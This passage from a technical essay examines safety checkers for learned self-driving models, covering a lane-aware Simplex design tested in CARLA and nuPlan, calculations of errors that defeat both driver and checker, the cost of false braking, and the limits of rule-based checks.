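Bansal and colleagues note that neither design guarantees safety in this case. They also write that using lanes introduces no new failure modes, but this is hard to reconcile with their formulas. If the lane estimate is a metre off, the new safety layer may assign an obstacle to the next lane and only release the throttle, where the old layer would have braked.

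This matters because the lanes come from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model. Its lane and obstacle outputs do not feed each other, so they count as independent under the paper's definition. But both come from shared layers, and a fault there can corrupt both at once and reach the safety layer through the lane output. The proof excludes this by assuming the lanes are correct.

### Stopped cars and finished routes

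The researchers tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded TransFuser++'s commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten times in each of two situations:

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: routes finished | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes finished |
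|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lane information prevented most of the needless stops and caused no collisions, but finished routes still took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5 because the car drove more cautiously. TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so the team tested replanning separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. With an obstacle in its lane, the car finished 29 of 39 routes. In those 29, the planner changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake.

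The mechanism works in these small tests. They don't cover the crossing, because the guarantee assumes stationary obstacles. It extends to obstacles moving away from the car, which suits motorways with separated traffic, but Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Errors that defeat both the driver and the checker

The case for a checker rests on multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose the learned driver makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) and the checker misses 1% of those errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any of them, a dangerous error goes uncaught once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour).

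Now suppose that 10% of the driver's errors happen in conditions that always defeat the checker too, such as spray that hides a pedestrian from every sensor. The checker still catches 99% of the others. The rate becomes:

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is once in about 92,000 hours instead of once in a million. A better checker hardly helps:

| Share of errors that defeat both | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses 0.1% of the rest |
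|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A better driving model may not help much either. If retraining removes every error except the shared ones, the driver's error rate falls tenfold, to 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the joint rate falls only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Retraining also invalidates any earlier estimate of how many of the driver's errors the checker catches, though it doesn't affect the proof about the checker.

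Shared sensors are one source of such errors. In the usual Simplex design, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes it, both controllers receive the same sensor data, so mud on a lens affects both. Shared computers are another source. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that an operating-system fault can crash the safety controller as well. Engineers can solve that problem by moving the checker to separate hardware, as *S3A* describes and openpilot does, but the checker will still miss a pedestrian who is absent from the data that both controllers receive.

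Measuring the shared errors takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 1% of real errors, developers need about 300 of them without a miss. At 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, collecting these takes 3 million hours. Injected errors require much less driving, but they can't be used to measure shared errors. Bansal and colleagues simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands from an empty road. The lidar could see the obstacle clearly, so the test excluded any cause that would have affected both the lidar and the learned driver.

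### Braking for nothing

A safety checker can be wrong when it disagrees with the driving model. Aslam and colleagues propose adding a second perception path that uses no AI and instead fits simple shapes to lidar points, but they stress that having two paths is not enough to determine which one describes the scene correctly. Their design switches to the simpler path when a monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data. The car could instead always act on the more cautious reading, but it would then brake for every false detection by either path.

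Even a very low error rate per check can produce many false stops. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in a million, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If the driving model errs once in 10,000 hours, the checker intervenes needlessly 360 times for each real error.

Developers can make the checker wait for confirmation before it acts, as Uber's software in Tempe did, but the delay uses up stopping distance. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which was a separate checker. A checker protects people only if its false interventions are rare enough for the developer to leave it on.

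### What the rules leave out

A safety checker can only enforce rules that somebody has written, using what its perception system detects. For example, a rule about distance doesn't stop the car from driving past a burning vehicle if the lane beside it is clear. Rules can also forbid the right action, such as crossing a solid line when a police officer waves the car across.

A pedestrian on the pavement is a harder case, because someone standing a metre from the car's path can step into it in less than a second, long before a car at 50 km/h could stop. If the checker allows for anyone beside the road stepping out at any moment, the car has to crawl along every busy street. A checker that reacts only to people already in the road accepts 50 km/h until the person steps out, which may be too late. A more useful rule requires the object's class, velocity and likely path, which are all fields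 in Autoware's object list.
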